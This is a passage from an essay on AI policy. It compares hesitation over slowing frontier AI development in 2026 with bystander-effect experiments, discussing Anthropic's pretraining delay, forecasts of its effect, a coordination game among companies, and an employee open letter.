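
- In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He proposed laws that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want evolving limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, according to Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*.
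- The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, wants to delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).
- Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Driving a little slower won't help, and "You need to stop the car!"

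The public is split in a similar way. Of the four options Quinnipiac offered, 30 percent of people chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. Together they make up 77 percent, but neither group is a majority. A bystander who decided to report smoke had an obvious way to do it, so the classic experiments are little help in understanding people who agree that something is wrong but disagree about what to do.

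### Anthropic's delay

Some companies have reached the last step. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

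The six-week delay seems to have given everyone else very little extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

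Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable. Such a rule can have a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if developers followed it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which is close to AGI, by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would add about a third of a year, while Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. Researchers would lose less than 14 days of work per model because they could keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

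These estimates agree partly because they come from the same model of AI progress, so they don't independently confirm each other. But whatever the exact number of days, a company can make a real commercial sacrifice and barely reduce the danger, whereas a student who reported the smoke would have done most of what was needed.

### How the conditions differ

The signs are ambiguous in both the waiting room and the AI industry. Ambiguity generally makes people less likely to act and more likely to be influenced by others. Most other conditions differ between the two settings, and some of these differences make action more likely while others make it less likely.

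| | The smoky waiting room | Signs of AGI in 2026 | Likely effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six minutes | Months or years | More chances for concern to spread, but also more reason to wait |
| Communication | Strangers who barely looked at each other | Polls, open letters and public argument | Toward action |
| Companions | Passive or hesitant | Some warn loudly, others are unconcerned | Toward action, unless the warnings lose credibility |
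| Price of acting | A short walk and perhaps some embarrassment | Revenue, jobs and a lead over rivals | Toward inaction |
| People needed | One | Several companies and probably governments | Toward inaction when people doubt that others will join in |

As Grace describes, extra time helps because one person can voice a worry and others can look into it. The students had only six minutes, so a group still slowly talking itself into leaving when time ran out would have counted as a failure. But time also encourages waiting, as in the timed versions of the volunteer's dilemma, where people held out to see whether someone else would volunteer first. Those players could see the clock, but if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, a company that plans to slow down at the last moment may easily miss that moment.

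The bystander evidence on communication is encouraging. Students responded more often when they could see each other's startled faces, and probably also when they were with a friend who talked openly. Public argument about AI gives people many chances to learn that others are worried. It also lets them hear from people who aren't worried, whereas the students in the smoky room could only guess whether the others were calm. So open discussion should correct false calm, but it won't necessarily cause alarm.

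Warnings about AI are loud. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Researchers have resigned from laboratories with public warnings, and in November a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Bickman's participants went for help sooner after another listener cried out in alarm, so such warnings should make others quicker to act. However, the Lemoine effect, if real, would weaken each new warning.

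Bickman's listener was too far away to fetch the experimenter, so nobody could fault her for staying put. But many of the people warning about AI are building it. A person who hears Amodei say that progress is too fast, and then sees his company train another model, gets conflicting signals. They might conclude that the danger can't be so serious, as they would if someone shouted "fire" and sat down again. Or they might accept Amodei's explanation that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. The classic experiments never tested a companion who raises the alarm and stays in his seat, so it is hard to say which signal would influence people more.

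The differences in the last two rows of the table most clearly make action less likely. People in volunteer's dilemma experiments volunteered less when it cost them more, and a six-week delay is a much bigger sacrifice than a walk down a corridor. The 2011 meta-analysis found that the bystander effect was weaker when helping carried a physical risk, but this gives little reason for optimism here. The finding mostly concerns people facing an obvious attacker, and it is about how much the presence of others matters, not how often people help overall.

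### Why one volunteer is not enough

One student could end the danger for everyone in the smoky room by reporting the smoke. Many people have reported dangers from AI, but no single researcher, and probably no single company, can stop AI development by quitting. In July, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help, but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Game theory shows why people can be completely convinced of a danger and still do nothing about it. Suppose five companies lead the field, and slowing down prevents a disaster only if all five do it. Slowing costs each company c, and preventing the disaster is worth b to it. If each of the other four slows down with probability p, independently, a company's own restraint makes the difference with probability p^4. It is worthwhile only if:

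p^4 > c/b

If c is a quarter of b, each company needs to think that every other company is at least 71 percent likely to slow down. If the companies become much more worried, so that b is 100 times c, the required confidence falls only to 32 percent. A company that thinks its rivals are less likely than that to slow down will carry on despite its worry. If all five companies think this way, none will slow down, and their low expectations of each other will prove correct.

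If a task instead needs only one volunteer, with five people and b again 100 times c, the equilibrium chance that nobody acts is about 0.3 percent. So greater conviction nearly solves the problem in the waiting room, but it isn't enough for the companies, which also need a reason to trust each other.

The example understates the value of partial restraint. A company that slows down alone might gain a few days for everyone, keep its own model safer, and perhaps inspire others. Amodei is relying on inspiring others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that when job candidates tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. This would work like the room of ten in Grace's argument, where each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave. OpenAI has also held back, pausing some training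 this year, as Altman and Brockman mention in the post Reece describes. It is unclear whether either company influenced the other.

The example is also too generous because it assumes that c is the only loss from failed restraint. If a careful company slows down and a careless one overtakes it, the danger might grow. Amodei worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. Lifland shares some of this concern but would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China raced ahead regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In the terms of the game, Lifland hopes that making the first sacrifice would raise China's estimate of p.

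An open letter can do some of this more easily. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. By signing, a company's senior staff let rivals know that they would at least consider slowing down together. Their signatures are weaker evidence of what they would do with billions of dollars at stake, since signing requires little sacrifice and the statement asked only for preparation.

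Most members of the public can't slow down an AI model, because they aren't building one. Much like the people on the sidewalk who told Derek Chauvin to get off George Floyd, they can demand that those with the power to stop do so, but can't easily stop things themselves. The number of people who act would therefore be a bad measure of how many are worried.

### What can be said for the comparison

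Widespread discussion of AI doesn't by itself make the smoke-filled room experiment irrelevant, because people can discuss evidence and still be influenced by those around them when they judge it. Yudkowsky argued that the signs of AGI would stay arguable, and people tend to argue about arguable signs. If the three students in the waiting room had been more talkative, they might have spent the six minutes debating whether the smoke was steam.

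However, if silence shows that people are inhibited and loud disagreement shows only that the signs are arguable, almost any reaction to AI will fit the analogy. The analogy is useful only if it predicts something that ordinary disagreement about the facts does not. It does predict, for example, that people will act sooner when their colleagues do, even if they have learned nothing new about the danger.

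The comparison seems stronger inside AI companies than among the public. Colleagues in a laboratory see each other every day, have similar training and know that the others understand the subject. Each of these could make a colleague's calm more persuasive. In one small experiment, passive companions held people back more when the companions' attitudes seemed similar to their own.

There are some signs of hidden worry too. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that many employees no longer think the companies' most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some want the companies to stop training new models entirely. The sources quoted stayed anonymous, possibly for fear of looking foolish, though people who discuss an employer's secrets have more obvious reasons to do so, such as keeping their jobs.

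The July statement is more revealing, because people had to sign it by name. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz cites a count made shortly after the statement appeared, which took each company's headcount from LinkedIn. About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind. Across the three companies, the share was about 4 percent.

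Many of the other 96 percent don't work on AI research, some may never have seen the statement, and some surely disagreed with it, so it would be wrong to treat them all as passive bystanders. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed, which may have made it easier for others at Anthropic to sign and could explain the gap between the companies. But worried people may also be more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and the count can't separate these explanations.

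Mowshowitz took the number and seniority of the signatories as evidence that support for preventing a catastrophe was stronger than people had thought. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project likewise revised his forecasts, largely because of the statement. If people who follow the laboratories closely had underestimated the level of concern, some of it must have been hard to see from outside. This is about the nearest thing to direct evidence of pluralistic ignorance over AI, though it comes from two observers and doesn't establish what the employees had believed about each other.

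The statement's mild wording may also have hidden some of the signers' worry. It opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or over 90 percent, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like this about its chance of collapse. Mowshowitz thinks the mild wording was right, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. They could both be right, since milder wording attracts more signatures, but a reader who doesn't know why it is mild may think the people who build AI are only a little concerned.
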